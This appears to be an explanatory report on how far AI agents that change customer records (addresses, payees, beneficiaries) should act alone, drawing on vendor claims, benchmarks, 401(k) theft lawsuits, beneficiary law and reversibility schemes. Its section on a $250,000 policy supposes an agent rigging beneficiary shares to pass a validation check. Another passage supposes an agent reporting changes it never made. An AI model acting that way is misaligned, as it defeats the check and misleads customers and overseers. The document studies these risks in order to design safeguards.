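# Limits and human confirmation for AI agents that change customer account data

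## What these agents do and which account changes are at issue

An account-servicing agent is an AI system that a company runs to read and change its customers' records. It combines a large language model, a program that takes in and produces text, with software tools that let it look up a customer, lock a card or replace the postal address on file. Unlike a chatbot that only explains how to change an address, the agent can change the record during the conversation, at any hour, with no employee present.

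In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes what FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, heard from its members about AI agents. He lists six types that firms are starting to explore. The first is the conversational agent, which works out what a user wants and carries out the task across several systems. The risks he names include agents acting without human validation and approval, and agents exceeding the authority the user gave or meant to give.

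### The path of one request

Suppose a bank's customer types "I have moved" and a new address into the chat in the bank's app. The bank's software sends the model this message along with the bank's standing instructions for the agent, the conversation so far, and a list of the available tools and the inputs each one needs. The model returns text, which may be a reply to the customer, such as a question about the postcode, or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs (for example, update address, this customer number, 15 Mill Lane). Ordinary program code then carries out the tool call or rejects it. If the code carries it out, the new address replaces the old one in the stored record, and the next statement or bank card goes to Mill Lane.

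A tool call that changes a stored record is a write action, while a read only looks something up. The model's output determines which one happens. A customer who says "I have moved" may want the address replaced on every account or on only one, or may be complaining that letters are not reaching them. The tool and inputs the model chooses determine which of these readings leads to a change in the record.

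A check can come before the model runs, when the app requires a login to open the chat. It can be in the standing instructions, or in the code between the tool call and the record. It can also come after the record is changed, as a notice to the old address or a waiting period during which the company blocks payouts and new cards.

Researchers who build simulated companies to test agents publish some of the agents' standing instructions, which give examples of written checks. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), a retailer's account desk may change only the default shipping address, and must restate the new address and wait for the requester to confirm it. The bank agent in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) has a longer policy. It must locate the client's record by email at the start of every conversation, refuse requests about any other user,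 look up the relevant details before it changes any data, and obtain a clear "yes". *τ-Knowledge* (2026) spreads the rules of its simulated bank through a collection of 698 documents, so the agent has to find the right policy, with its steps, conditions and named tools, before it can act properly.

Rules of this kind are text instructions, so they work only when the model follows them. The model can miss a rule in a long conversation, and a persistent customer may persuade it to make an exception. A check in the code applies even when the model doesn't follow the rules. For example, the address tool can reject every call unless the system has a record that the customer passed an identity check and pressed "confirm".

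Many real and simulated systems mix the two. *FraudBench* (2026), which reuses the *τ-Knowledge* bank to test agents against fraud, gives its agent 17 tools, including ones for contact changes, PIN changes and transfers. The agent must unlock some of them before use and retrieve the governing policy document to learn which tool applies. To verify a caller's identity, it must match two of four personal details and then make a log entry. According to *FraudBench*, this check matters most in the simulated bank because the success of several kinds of fraud depends on whether the agent verifies the caller correctly before taking privileged actions. The agent itself has to apply the check, so skipping it removes the main defence.

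### The records that matter

| Record | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Postal address | Where statements, cards, PIN letters and cheques go |
| Email address | Where notices and password-reset links go |
| Phone number | Where calls and one-time codes go |
| Bank details for payouts | Which account receives a pension, claim, refund or withdrawal |
| Payees | Which recipients the customer can pay from a saved list |
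| Beneficiaries | Who receives a policy, pension or account when its owner dies |

Companies often use a customer's postal address, email address and phone number to identify the customer as well as to contact them. Changing the phone number can therefore change who can pass the next identity check.

Self-service systems without AI already handle some of these records differently from others. According to the Scottish Public Pensions Agency's *teachers login and registration* page, members can update their email address, phone number and home address in a new portal, and retired members can also update their bank details there. Members still have to use the agency's older portal to say who should receive the pension.

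"Beneficiary" has two meanings. Banks in some countries use it for a payee. For example, the agent in *τ-Emotion-Bench* can "add and verify beneficiaries" and then start transfers to them. Pension schemes and life insurers use it for the person who receives the money when the owner dies. Under the Municipal Pension Plan's *Name or change your beneficiary* guidance, members provide the nominee's full name, date of birth and relationship to them, and can also nominate an organisation or a trust.

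A wrong payee can lose the customer money on the next payment, but the customer may spot the error on a statement. A wrong beneficiary nomination has no effect until the owner has died, when nobody can ask what the owner meant. Below, "payee" means a saved recipient of payments, and "beneficiary" means the person who receives the money when the owner dies. Product literature does not always make this distinction. Kore.ai's *Account updates*, a vendor's page for banks, advertises agents that update "beneficiaries" without specifying which kind, so a buyer would need to ask before setting any limit.

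### Who is on the other end

Account changes are easiest to handle when the customer has already logged in. Ulster Bank's *Meet Cora, your AI Assistant* describes an assistant that anyone can open on parts of the public website. Customers who log in to the app or online banking before starting the chat get additional support, including address updates, PIN reminders and reports of lost or stolen cards. The agent can use the login as evidence of who is typing, although a login strong enough for reading a balance may be too weak for changing where money is sent.

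Someone locked out of an account offers no such evidence. A March 2026 update to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* announces an AI support assistant for users of both services and the start of a rollout to people who need help logging in, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's product page lists password resets, help with regaining access and changes of contact information among the assistant's tasks, on Facebook first. A person who has lost access to both phone and email needs the company to replace the details it would normally use to check who they are, and a thief can claim the same loss.

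A customer may also use their own agent, an AI system that they chose and another firm built. IBM's *Personal AI Agents* (2026), a white paper for insurers, lists several names for such a system, including "third party consumer agent", which emphasizes that it is outside the insurer. The insurer did not write the agent's instructions and cannot see what the customer told it. Companies differ on how much access to give these agents. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest US banks refuse access to agents that use a customer's login.

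### Identity, authorization and confirmation

Identity checking establishes who is asking, authorization establishes whether that person may make the change, and confirmation establishes whether they want exactly this change. A company can get one of these right and another wrong. A daughter who calls about her father's pension may prove who she is but have no right to redirect his payments. A power of attorney may give her that right, but the agent may still mishear "15 Mill Lane" as "50 Mill Lane".

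The bank policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* covers identity with an email lookup, authorization with a ban on helping with other users' accounts, and confirmation with a required clear "yes". The email lookup finds the right record, but it is a weak identity check because anyone who knows the customer's email address can supply it.

Commercial products use more extensive identity checks. Creatio's *Account servicing agent*, documentation for a product that banks can install, describes a check on a combination of full name, date of birth, phone number, and the last four digits of a bank card or US social security number. The agent compares the answers with the bank's records before it opens any account data. Eltropy, which sells software to credit unions, claims that its agent starts an identity check within the conversation when a request is sensitive. This resembles a step-up check, an additional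 check that a company requires when an action is too risky to allow on the strength of the login alone.

Checking the data itself is a separate task. Abrient, a little-known vendor of insurance software, claims that its agent compares a new address with postal databases. This can catch a misspelled street name, but a thief's address is usually real too, so a match is no evidence that the policyholder lives there.

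### Which human is in the loop

Vendors often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part before or while the agent acts. That person may be the customer or an employee, and Creatio's product has examples of both. When a customer asks for a transfer in the chat, the agent finds the recipient in the transfer history, collects the amount and sends a draft to the banking app, where the customer confirms it. When a customer needs a replacement card, the agent writes a service request and assigns it to the bank's support team. When a customer reports a card stolen, the agent locks it immediately, without waiting for the customer or an employee to confirm.

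Customer confirmation and staff approval catch different failures. The customer knows where they live and what they asked for, so they have a fair chance of catching a mistake when the screen displays "50 Mill Lane". An employee looking at the same screen can't tell whether the number is right. But customer confirmation doesn't help if the person in the chat is an impostor, because they will confirm the address they supplied. An employee might notice that the request came ten minutes after a password reset, or that the scheme's rules require a signed form.

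Some suppliers provide for both customer confirmation and human approval. The Paypers' *Backbase rolls out Conversational Banking* describes a product from Backbase, a Dutch banking-software company, that requires explicit customer confirmation for consequential requests and lets each bank set the points at which its agents need human approval. At Starling Bank in the UK, the assistant prepares a voice payment and the customer then authorises it with a tap, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank launches voice payments via AI assistant* (2026).

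In other cases, an employee uses the agent on the customer's behalf. TELUS Digital's *Guide to the Agentforce Banking Service Assistant* describes a Salesforce product in which a bank's representative, while talking to the customer, asks the agent to handle a lost card or a disputed fee. The agent pulls the account data and creates the case. The representative starts the action, but it is possible that nobody reviews what the agent then writes. A vendor's claim that there is a "human in the loop" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the vendor specifies who that person is, what they see, and whether they can stop the change.

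### What vendors sell and what companies have put into use

Vendors make the boldest claims. Abrient advertises that its agent resolves address changes and beneficiary updates "autonomously" in under 60 seconds, for categories of request that the insurer has approved. It gives the typical turnaround as three to five days. Ushur, which also sells to insurers, lists address and beneficiary updates alongside password resets. Kore.ai says that its agents validate identity and then change contact details, cards and beneficiaries across a bank's core systems, and it promises a 30 to 50 percent reduction in manual update requests. It does not say on its page who, if anyone, confirms a change. These sales claims show that vendors offer such changes, but they are not evidence that the agents make them safely.

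Salesforce's *Agentforce for Financial Services* lists new agent actions for PIN resets, card locks and billing-date changes, but the action names show that each one creates a case, meaning a work item for someone or something else to complete. An agent that can only open cases cannot by itself cause a customer's post to go to the wrong address. In TELUS Digital's account of fee reversals, however, the agent first creates a case, and a further action can then complete the reversal without a separate manual step. Creatio's documentation covers card locks, service requests and transfer drafts, but does not list address edits among the agent's tasks.

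The institutions' own statements are harder to interpret. Cora, the assistant on Ulster Bank's website, belongs to NatWest Group, which reports 12.9 million retail conversations with it in 2025. Ulster Bank says that Cora "can help you update" an address, phone number, email address or name. NatWest International's *Meet Cora, your AI Assistant* says that the assistant can help update contact details, arrange a posted PIN reminder and order a new card. This combination matters because a PIN reminder is only as safe as the address it goes to. Lloyds Bank's *Meet our virtual assistant* also offers help with address and phone number updates.

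"Help you update" could mean that the assistant links to a form, fills in the form for the customer to submit, or changes the record itself. Only the last is a write action by the agent, and neither Ulster Bank nor NatWest International says which it means. Even if the assistant does change the record, a language model may not control the edit. NatWest Group reports that generative AI powered 21 of Cora's customer journeys by the end of 2025, up from four. The feature it describes as agentic, which was then in testing with a select group, answers questions about spending.

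Money movements are sometimes easier to classify. Starling Bank says a business customer can tell its assistant to set aside 20 percent of last month's earnings for tax, and the assistant will work out the sum and transfer it to a "Space", a separate pot within the customer's own account. The customer has to tap to make a payment to someone else. Backbase says its product is in production at more than ten banks. It gives the examples of blocking and replacing a lost card, checking a payment and moving a service request forward.

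Insurers and pension administrators have described narrower uses. Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026) reports that the US insurer has an AI assistant that answers calls from customers who want to file a car damage claim, a very different task from editing a policyholder's bank details. Milliman, which administers retirement plans, describes in *Elevating participant support through AI powered call center* AI that trains call staff through role-play and takes notes for them, while the staff themselves help members through a beneficiary change. Mercer, a pensions consultancy, attaches heavy caveats to its AI agent and is still considering how such agents could use members' personal data within the regulations. It is still hard to find a bank, insurer or pension administrator that says publicly and plainly which account changes its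 agent makes unaided.

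## How address and beneficiary changes lead to theft and to costly mistakes

A fraudulent or mistaken change to an address, phone number or beneficiary leads to a loss later, when the company sends a code, a card or a payment to the details on file. That may be weeks after the change or, for a beneficiary, decades. The delay helps thieves because no money is missing when they make the change. It also lets an honest mistake remain in a record until it becomes expensive.

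### The order of events in a theft

A thief usually starts with a few facts about the account owner, such as a date of birth and the last digits of a social security number, or with a password that the owner typed into a fake website. These can be enough to pass a weak identity check. The thief then gains control of a contact detail, either by asking the company to replace it or by breaking into the owner's email. By the time the thief asks for the money, the company is sending its warnings to the thief, along with the one-time codes it uses to check that a caller is the owner.

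Suppose a thief tells a bank's agent on Monday that she has lost her phone, and gives a new number. On Tuesday she clicks "forgot password" and the bank texts a code to that number. On Wednesday she logs in and orders a transfer, which the bank checks by sending another code to the same phone. Both codes match, so the bank's records show two passed checks, but the bank verified her identity only once, on Monday, when the request seemed to involve no money.

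Honest customers lose phones, forget passwords and move money every day, so an agent that sees only the current conversation, and not the account's other activity that week, has little reason to refuse a request for help with any of these.

The FBI's public warning *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes a version in which the owner unwittingly helps. Criminals pose as bank staff, perhaps claiming to have spotted fraudulent purchases, and persuade the owner to give up a password and a one-time code. They then log in to the real website and, in nearly all cases of this kind according to the FBI, change the password, which locks the owner out. They quickly wire the money to accounts they control, many of them linked to cryptocurrency wallets, and it is then hard to trace or recover.

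A thief can also divert codes without changing the company's records. In a SIM swap, the thief persuades a phone carrier to move the owner's number to a SIM card in the thief's phone. The company still has the right number on file, but its texts now go to the thief.

Two US lawsuits show the sequence in unusual detail, because the company that ran the accounts investigated each theft and its findings reached the victim. Both concern 401(k) plans, which are workplace retirement accounts, and in both the recordkeeper, which keeps members' records and handles their requests, was Alight Solutions. The thieves dealt with human phone staff and ordinary web pages, but an AI agent with the same tools would have received the same requests.

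### Disberry v. Colgate-Palmolive

Paula Disberry worked for Colgate-Palmolive from 1993 to 2004 and left her savings in its 401(k) plan when she returned to England. By 2020 she had lived in South Africa for about twelve years and had just over $750,000 in the plan. The following account comes from a summary of her complaint by NAPA, a US trade association for retirement plan advisers. Her allegations were never tested at trial.

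On January 29, 2020, someone claiming to be Disberry phoned the plan's call centre, which Alight ran, and asked to update the contact information on file. Alight posted a temporary PIN to the existing address in South Africa, where only the real owner should have received it, but the thief or an accomplice intercepted it. According to the complaint, the South African postal service was known to be insecure, and Alight should also have told Disberry about the PIN by phone or email.

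The thief called back on February 24, used the temporary PIN to set a permanent one, and had the account's phone number and email address replaced. Later that month the thief asked for instructions on resetting the online user ID and password, and followed them. On March 9 the thief logged in and added details for a Bank of America account with a Las Vegas address.

On March 17 the thief requested the entire balance by direct deposit and changed the postal address from South Africa to Las Vegas. A representative explained that the plan did not pay out by direct deposit, so the thief asked for a cheque to be sent to the new address, which had been on file for less than a day. The plan processed the payout of $751,430.53 on March 20, and the cheque was for $601,144.42 after tax withholding. A notice confirming the payment was also sent to Las Vegas.

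Disberry found out only because she tried to log in around August and could not. On September 14, almost six months after the payout, the call centre told her the account was empty.

The complaint alleges that the defendants broke their own rule by not waiting 14 days after the address change before paying. On the dates given, the gap was three days. A 14-day wait would have held the cheque until the end of March, but Disberry did not try to log in until August, so the wait would have helped only if somebody had also contacted her using her old details. According to PLANADVISER's *All 3 Defendants Move to Dismiss Cybersecurity ERISA Suit*, the complaint alleges that Alight never contacted the previous phone number or email address when they changed. The wait would also have had to run from the address change. The phone number and email address had changed 22 days before the payout request,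 so a 14-day wait counted only from those changes would already have expired.

There were other warning signs. According to the complaint, Alight's investigation found at least seven further phone calls and eleven further login attempts in the first half of 2020 in which the thief or an accomplice failed to get through. Kelley Drye's *Colgate-Palmolive 401(k) Theft Case Settles on Undisclosed Terms, Leaving Open Questions*, a law firm's note, points to another alleged red flag, that the new phone number and email address were from one country and the new postal address from another. Disberry was 52, so withdrawing everything at once triggered a tax penalty that most savers would try to avoid. None of these facts proves fraud, and someone who saw only the final request would miss several of them.

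According to the complaint, the same thief also tried to take money from Disberry's traditional Colgate-Palmolive pension, which Alight did not administer, and from a pension with another former employer, the Momentum Gibraltar Pension Plan. The thief changed some of her personal details at both plans, but neither paid out. The Colgate-Palmolive pension would not pay a lump sum without proof of identity such as a passport or driving licence. The Gibraltar plan sent alerts to the phone number and email address it had held before the change, and called Disberry's financial adviser. This account covers one thief and three plans, and comes from a plaintiff who had an interest in the contrast, so it cannot show how often such measures work. It does suggest that a company can accept a fraudulent change to an account and still prevent the theft.

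Disberry sued in July 2022. She named the Colgate-Palmolive committee responsible for the plan, Alight, and Bank of New York Mellon, which held the plan's assets and had issued the cheque. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the bank from the case but let the claims against the committee and Alight go ahead (*Disberry v. Emp. Rels. Comm. of Colgate-Palmolive*, 2022). The parties then reached a tentative settlement, and the court dismissed the suit on September 4, 2024, according to the legal news service Law360's case page, *Disberry v. Employee Relations Committee of the Colgate-Palmolive Company et al* (2022). Kelley Drye notes that the terms are undisclosed and that the court never decided whether anyone had to restore the stolen money.

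### Bartnett v. Abbott Laboratories

Heide Bartnett, who retired from the healthcare company Abbott Laboratories, had more than $362,500 in its retirement plan. The thief in her case did not need to change her contact details, apparently because the thief could already read her email.

Groom Law Group's *New Lawsuit Alleges Fiduciary Breaches by Plan Sponsor and Recordkeeper* (2020) describes the theft as alleged in the complaint. On December 29, 2018, the thief clicked "forgot password" on the plan's website and entered Bartnett's date of birth and the last four digits of her social security number. The site allegedly let the user either answer security questions or receive a one-time code by email. The thief chose the code, got in, changed the password and added a SunTrust Bank account.

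Two days later someone phoned the call centre, claimed to be Bartnett and said that an online withdrawal had not gone through. PLANADVISER's *Abbott Lab Defense Again Succeeds in ERISA Case* reports the court's summary of what happened next. The representative read out a home address and asked whether the caller still lived there. This gave the caller information that another company might use as a security question. The representative then explained that a new bank account had to be on file for seven days before it could receive money.

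On January 8, ten days after adding the SunTrust account, the thief phoned again. The representative asked no security questions and sent a one-time code to the email address on file. The thief supplied the code and asked for $245,000, and the representative arranged the transfer. On January 9 the thief called to check on progress and learned that the money would be available on January 14.

A letter about the transfer went out by ordinary post on January 9 and reached Bartnett on January 14, the day the money became available. She called the next day, and the call centre froze the account at once. She claims that she had asked for notices by email and could have stopped the transfer if this one had been emailed, although the thief seems to have been reading her email and might have deleted the warning. Groom Law Group reports that some days after the break-in, Bartnett's husband answered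 the security questions, regained access to the online account and changed its password. But a new password does not remove a bank account that a thief has already added, and the thief made the successful payout request by phone.

The seven-day rule worked as written in this case, but the theft still succeeded. A waiting period protects only an owner who learns of the change in time to object. Here the representative told the thief how long to wait. An AI agent whose job is to explain the company's rules would probably do the same unless its instructions or tools prevented it.

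Bartnett got back $108,485.02 of the money, according to Abbott Laboratories' *Abbott Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2020). About $136,500 was still missing. Abbott offered a further payment, which she rejected. She called it a "take-it-or-leave-it" offer that covered only a fraction of what the thief had taken, according to *Court Finds Sponsor Not Liable for Plan Account Theft*, a note by the pensions consultancy October Three.

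She had sued in April 2020. That October, NAPA reports, Judge Thomas Durkin dismissed the claims against Abbott but allowed those against Alight to proceed because Alight had paid out the money. Groom Law Group's *Cybertheft Lawsuit* adds that Alight's formal answer broadly accepted her description of how the theft happened but denied liability, so the facts are somewhat firmer than in Disberry's case. The judge dismissed the claims against Abbott again in February 2021. On July 12, 2021, according to the legal newsletter Mealey's (2021), Bartnett and the plan fiduciaries filed a joint dismissal "with prejudice", which means that she cannot bring the same claims again. The court had decided only that her claims against Alight deserved a hearing.

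### What official figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims of online crime. In its November 2025 warning, the FBI reported more than 5,100 account takeover complaints since January, with losses above $262 million. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses for the whole year. Oddly, the full-year figures show fewer complaints than the November figures but higher losses. The FBI may have reclassified some complaints in between, so both sets of numbers are best treated as approximate. The average loss, based on the annual figures, is about $76,500 per complaint.

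Diverted payments cost far more in total. The FBI recorded 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. Criminals break into or imitate an email account that a business trusts and divert the business's payments to themselves, often by supplying "new bank details" for a real supplier or employee. A company's AI agent that can change payout details based on an emailed request would be open to the same trick. SIM swaps were much rarer, with 971 complaints and $17.4 million in losses.

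Thieves use the same method to steal public benefits. The US Social Security Administration lets people change the bank account that receives their monthly payment. Its inspector general has investigated thieves who take over a recipient's online account, or open one in the recipient's name, and redirect the deposit. The victim may not notice until the payment fails to arrive.

The FBI's totals include only what victims reported, and they do not separate thefts that began with a changed phone number or address from those that began with a stolen password. They also leave out account takeovers whose losses were recorded under another category. The law firm Adams and Reese says in its summary, *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, that account takeover has increasingly appeared as the starting point for other frauds, including business email compromise.

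These crimes are also rare compared with ordinary requests. Abbott Laboratories told the court that Alight had processed more than 340 million benefits and human-resources transactions in 2017. Anyone setting limits for an agent has to find a few very expensive requests among a huge number of honest ones, and each extra check falls mostly on honest customers.

### Mistakes with no thief involved

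An agent can also damage a record when the right person asks for a legitimate change. Most of these mistakes happened with clerks and web forms long before AI agents existed. A clerk's slip usually affects one customer, but a fault in an agent's instructions or tools can repeat in every similar conversation until someone notices. The examples here show only what can go wrong, and companies can test their agents to measure how often it does.

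An agent can change the wrong customer's record even when it asks for confirmation. For example, Robert Hale and his son, also Robert Hale, live at the same address and use the same insurer. The son says he is moving out. The agent searches by name and postcode, finds two records and edits the father's. It then reads back the new address, which is correct, and the son says yes. He can't spot the mistake because he never sees the customer number, which is his father's. The father's post now goes to the son's flat, including letters the father may not want his son to read. If the confirmation message had included a date of birth or part of a policy number, the son could have checked whether the record was his.

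An agent can apply an address change to too few policies or too many. Suppose a customer with car, home and life insurance says "I've moved", and the agent updates only the policy it has open. Premium reminders for the life policy continue to go to the old house. If the customer misses enough of them, the policy can lapse, and the family may not find out until they make a claim. An agent makes the opposite mistake if a mother gives her student daughter's new address for one car policy and it redirects the mother's pension letters there too.

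Beneficiary changes make this worse because people often assume one instruction covers all their pensions and policies. A workplace pension, employer life insurance and a private policy normally have separate beneficiary designations, and different companies may hold them. An agent at one company can't update designations held elsewhere, but it can tell the customer which policies it has changed and which of their other policies with that company still name someone else.

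When an owner names several beneficiaries, their shares should total 100 percent. A model may mishear a figure, leave someone out, or round three equal shares to 33 percent each, which leaves one percent unassigned. Ordinary code can and should reject any other total, but shares that total 100 percent may still be divided incorrectly among the beneficiaries.

**Erasing a backup beneficiary.** Owners can usually name a backup (contingent) beneficiary, who receives the money if the first choice has already died. Suppose an owner has named his wife first and his two children as backups, and asks the agent to correct the spelling of his wife's name. In some systems, the update tool replaces the whole list of beneficiaries each time. If the agent sends a list containing only the wife's corrected name, the children disappear from the record. The spelling is now correct and the shares still total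 100 percent, so the mistake may go unnoticed. It matters only if the wife dies before her husband, in which case the money may go to his estate instead of to the children.

**An agent may mistake a question for an instruction.** A woman going through a divorce asks, "Can I take my husband off my policy?" She may want to know whether the law or the insurer allows it, or what would happen if she did. An agent with an update tool might remove him. It might also change the beneficiary when a customer asks, "What if I left it all to my sister?" But people often phrase instructions as questions ("Could you change my address?"), so an agent that never acted on questions would miss real requests.

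An agent may also tell a customer that it has made a change when it has not, perhaps because the tool call failed or because the agent opened a case that nobody completed. The customer then stops following up. A missed call may reveal that a phone number was never updated, but an unchanged beneficiary may go unnoticed until the account owner dies.

### A wrong share on a $250,000 policy

Suppose the owner of a $250,000 life insurance policy asks for 50 percent to go to Ana, 30 percent to Ben and 20 percent to Carla. The AI agent records Carla's share as 10 percent, so the shares add up to only 90 percent. Each person's payout then depends on how the insurer treats the missing 10 percent.

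| What happens | Ana | Ben | Carla | Estate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The owner's wishes: 50, 30 and 20 percent | $125,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 10 percent recorded for Carla; the rest goes to the estate | $125,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 percent recorded for Carla; the insurer scales the shares up to 100 | $138,889 | $83,333 | $27,778 | $0 |
| The agent "corrects" the total by giving Ana 60 percent | $150,000 | $75,000 | $25,000 | $0 |

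If the missing $25,000 goes to the estate, it passes under the owner's will, or under the default inheritance rules if there is no will. Creditors may have a claim on it first. If the insurer scales the shares up, each person receives their recorded share divided by 90 percent. Carla would receive $250,000 × 10 ÷ 90, or about $27,778, leaving her about $22,000 short.

The last row may be the worst, even though the record looks tidy. Suppose the system rejects the agent's first attempt with the message that the shares must total 100. A person would probably look again at what they meant. A model trying to complete its task may find numbers that the system accepts, for example by raising Ana's share to 60 percent. The total then passes the check, and Carla loses half of what the owner intended. To prevent this, the company can have the agent go back to the owner whenever the system rejects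 the numbers, and show the owner each name with its percentage before saving anything.

### Why beneficiary errors surface late

A wrong beneficiary name can go unnoticed while the owner is alive, because the beneficiary isn't due any payments and the company may never contact them. The name may appear on an annual statement, but an owner who believes the agent made the change correctly has little reason to check it.

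After the account owner dies, the family may remember what the owner told them, but they also stand to gain from their own version. If an agent made the change in a chat, the conversation may be the only direct evidence of what the owner asked for. That evidence is lost if the company deleted the conversation after a year or kept only the agent's summary.

The owner can easily correct the record by making a new designation, but nobody can do it for them after they die. An insurer facing two plausible claims can pay the money into court and let the claimants argue over it, a procedure that US lawyers call interpleader. That protects the insurer from paying twice, but the family loses time and has to pay legal fees. If the insurer has already paid the wrong person, the rightful heirs may have to sue a relative who has spent the money.

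In many US states, courts will accept an incomplete beneficiary change if the owner clearly meant to make it and did nearly everything the policy required. But claimants have to prove this, and the state rules do not always apply to benefits from an employer.

### When the form on file decides who is paid

ERISA, a US federal law, governs most private employers' retirement and life insurance plans. It requires plan administrators to follow the plan's documents, and two Supreme Court decisions show that this can send the money to someone the family did not expect.

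David Egelhoff named his wife, Donna Rae, as the beneficiary of the life insurance and pension he had through his employer, Boeing. They divorced in 1994, and he died a little over two months later without changing the forms. Washington State law automatically cancelled such designations on divorce, and his children claimed the money under that law. In *Egelhoff v. Egelhoff* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrode the state law for these plans, so his former wife remained the beneficiary. The majority reasoned that administrators should be able to pay according to the plan documents without working out which state's law applied to each death.

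In 1974 William Kennedy named his wife, Liv, as beneficiary of his savings plan at the chemical company DuPont, with no backup. They divorced in 1994, and under the divorce decree she gave up any interest in his retirement plans. He then named his daughter as beneficiary of his DuPont pension plan but did not change the form for the savings plan. After he died in 2001, DuPont paid Liv about $400,000 from the savings plan. In *Kennedy v. Plan Administrator for DuPont Savings and Investment Plan* (2009), the Supreme Court unanimously held that DuPont had been right to pay the person named on the form, despite the divorce decree.

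Kennedy's case resembles the mistake of updating one policy but not the others. The 1974 form had no effect for 27 years, and one more form would have sent the money elsewhere. The Court left open whether his estate could sue Liv for the money after the plan had paid her. At least two federal appeals courts have since allowed such suits in similar cases, but a suit of this kind comes after the payment, and the family bears its cost and risk.

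Both men had chosen the people on their forms, even if they later had reason to choose differently. Neither decision dealt with a designation the owner never asked for, such as one an agent entered by mistake. A family could argue that such an entry is not a designation at all, but they would still have to show what the owner asked for, and the administrator may already have paid the person on file.

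The outcome can be the reverse for a policy bought privately, because state law usually governs it. In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that cancels a former spouse's designation on divorce, even for a man who had bought his policy before the law passed. He had named his children as backups, so they were next in line. If an AI agent had erased that backup designation during an earlier edit, the children could not have relied on it.

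In many UK workplace pensions, the trustees decide who receives a lump sum on death and treat the member's nomination as guidance. A mistaken nomination can still mislead the trustees, but they can consider other evidence. An agent that tells every customer "your money will go to the person you name" will be wrong in some cases.

### Changes that need someone else's agreement

A beneficiary change can be invalid even if the account owner passes identity checks and clearly confirms it. Most US 401(k) plans must pay a married member's balance to the surviving spouse unless the spouse has agreed in writing to another beneficiary, with a notary or plan representative as witness. If a married member tells an agent to leave everything to his brother, the agent can record the brother's name. Without the wife's witnessed consent, however, the plan will still owe the money to her, and the brother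 may not find out until after the member dies.

A later marriage can have the same effect even if nobody edits the record. If a single man names his sister and marries years later, his wife generally takes priority, although some plans require the marriage to have lasted a year. ERISA does not impose the same consent rule on employer life insurance, so one employer can offer a retirement plan that needs the spouse's signature and a life insurance plan that doesn't. In some states, married couples jointly own most of what they earn, and a spouse may have a claim to part of a private policy if shared income paid the premiums.

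An owner can also give up the right to change a beneficiary by naming an irrevocable one. The owner then cannot remove that person or reduce their share without their consent. People often do this as part of a divorce settlement, to guarantee that a former spouse or a child will receive the money. The owner may later forget about the designation, or may hope that the insurer has forgotten it.

When a beneficiary designation is irrevocable, the owner's confirmation provides no protection, because the owner is the one person who gains from ignoring the restriction. The agent needs to see whether the designation is irrevocable, and the company's code should block the change until the beneficiary consents. In Quebec, naming a husband or wife in the policy is irrevocable unless the owner states otherwise. A record there may show only "spouse, 100%", with no indication that the policyholder cannot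 change it alone.

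## Deciding which changes an agent may make alone

A company has four options for each write action: let the agent make the change alone, require the customer's confirmation, require an employee's approval, or withhold the tool. Regulators leave most of this decision to firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issues non-binding recommendations. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), proposed human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above set thresholds. The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector* reports that the final guidance recommends clear, risk-based triggers for human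 approval. A company can easily set a dollar threshold for payments, but it needs other criteria for changes that don't involve an amount, such as a new address.

### Five criteria

The same address tool can expose one customer to a $40 loss and another to the loss of a $750,000 pension. A company can therefore set different limits for different accounts, based on the most that a wrong change could plausibly cost.

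A company can usually restore the old value in a record within seconds, but recovering the money from a cashed cheque may take months or prove impossible. To judge how reversible a change is, the company therefore has to consider which of its effects it could undo.

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the less the company can usually recover. A customer may notice a wrong email address within weeks, when an expected notice does not come, but a wrong beneficiary can stay in the record for decades.

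One factor is whether the change redirects money or security messages. A customer's phone number is a minor detail if only a delivery driver uses it, but if it receives one-time codes, it determines who can pass the next identity check. To know which case applies, a company has to list every system that uses the field, including those the agent never accesses.

**Other people's rights.** A spouse, a joint owner or an irrevocable beneficiary may have a right that the customer's confirmation cannot override.

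*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026), a study of accountability in AI agents generally, gives a similar list. Shi and DiFranzo argue for concentrating human attention before an agent acts when the change is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when the action affects people other than the one who asked for it. They add that a check after a payment or a record change comes too late.

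### What counts as reversible

Three research proposals from 2026 sort agents' actions largely by how hard they are to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, each with a suggested limit on what the agent may do.

| Class | What it would take to undo the action | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
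| R1, restorable | Write back the earlier state, which is on record and which no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | Take a known further step, at a limited cost, to reach an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Involve a person or an outside process, or spend unlimited effort; includes changes to access and credentials | Ask every time |
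| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as when the agent has disclosed information | Never act alone |

An action takes the class of its most serious effect, and an unrecognized action counts as R4. A person can still authorize an R4 action explicitly.

R1 matters most for account changes because it is the highest class in which the agent may change something without asking. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it. The company must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

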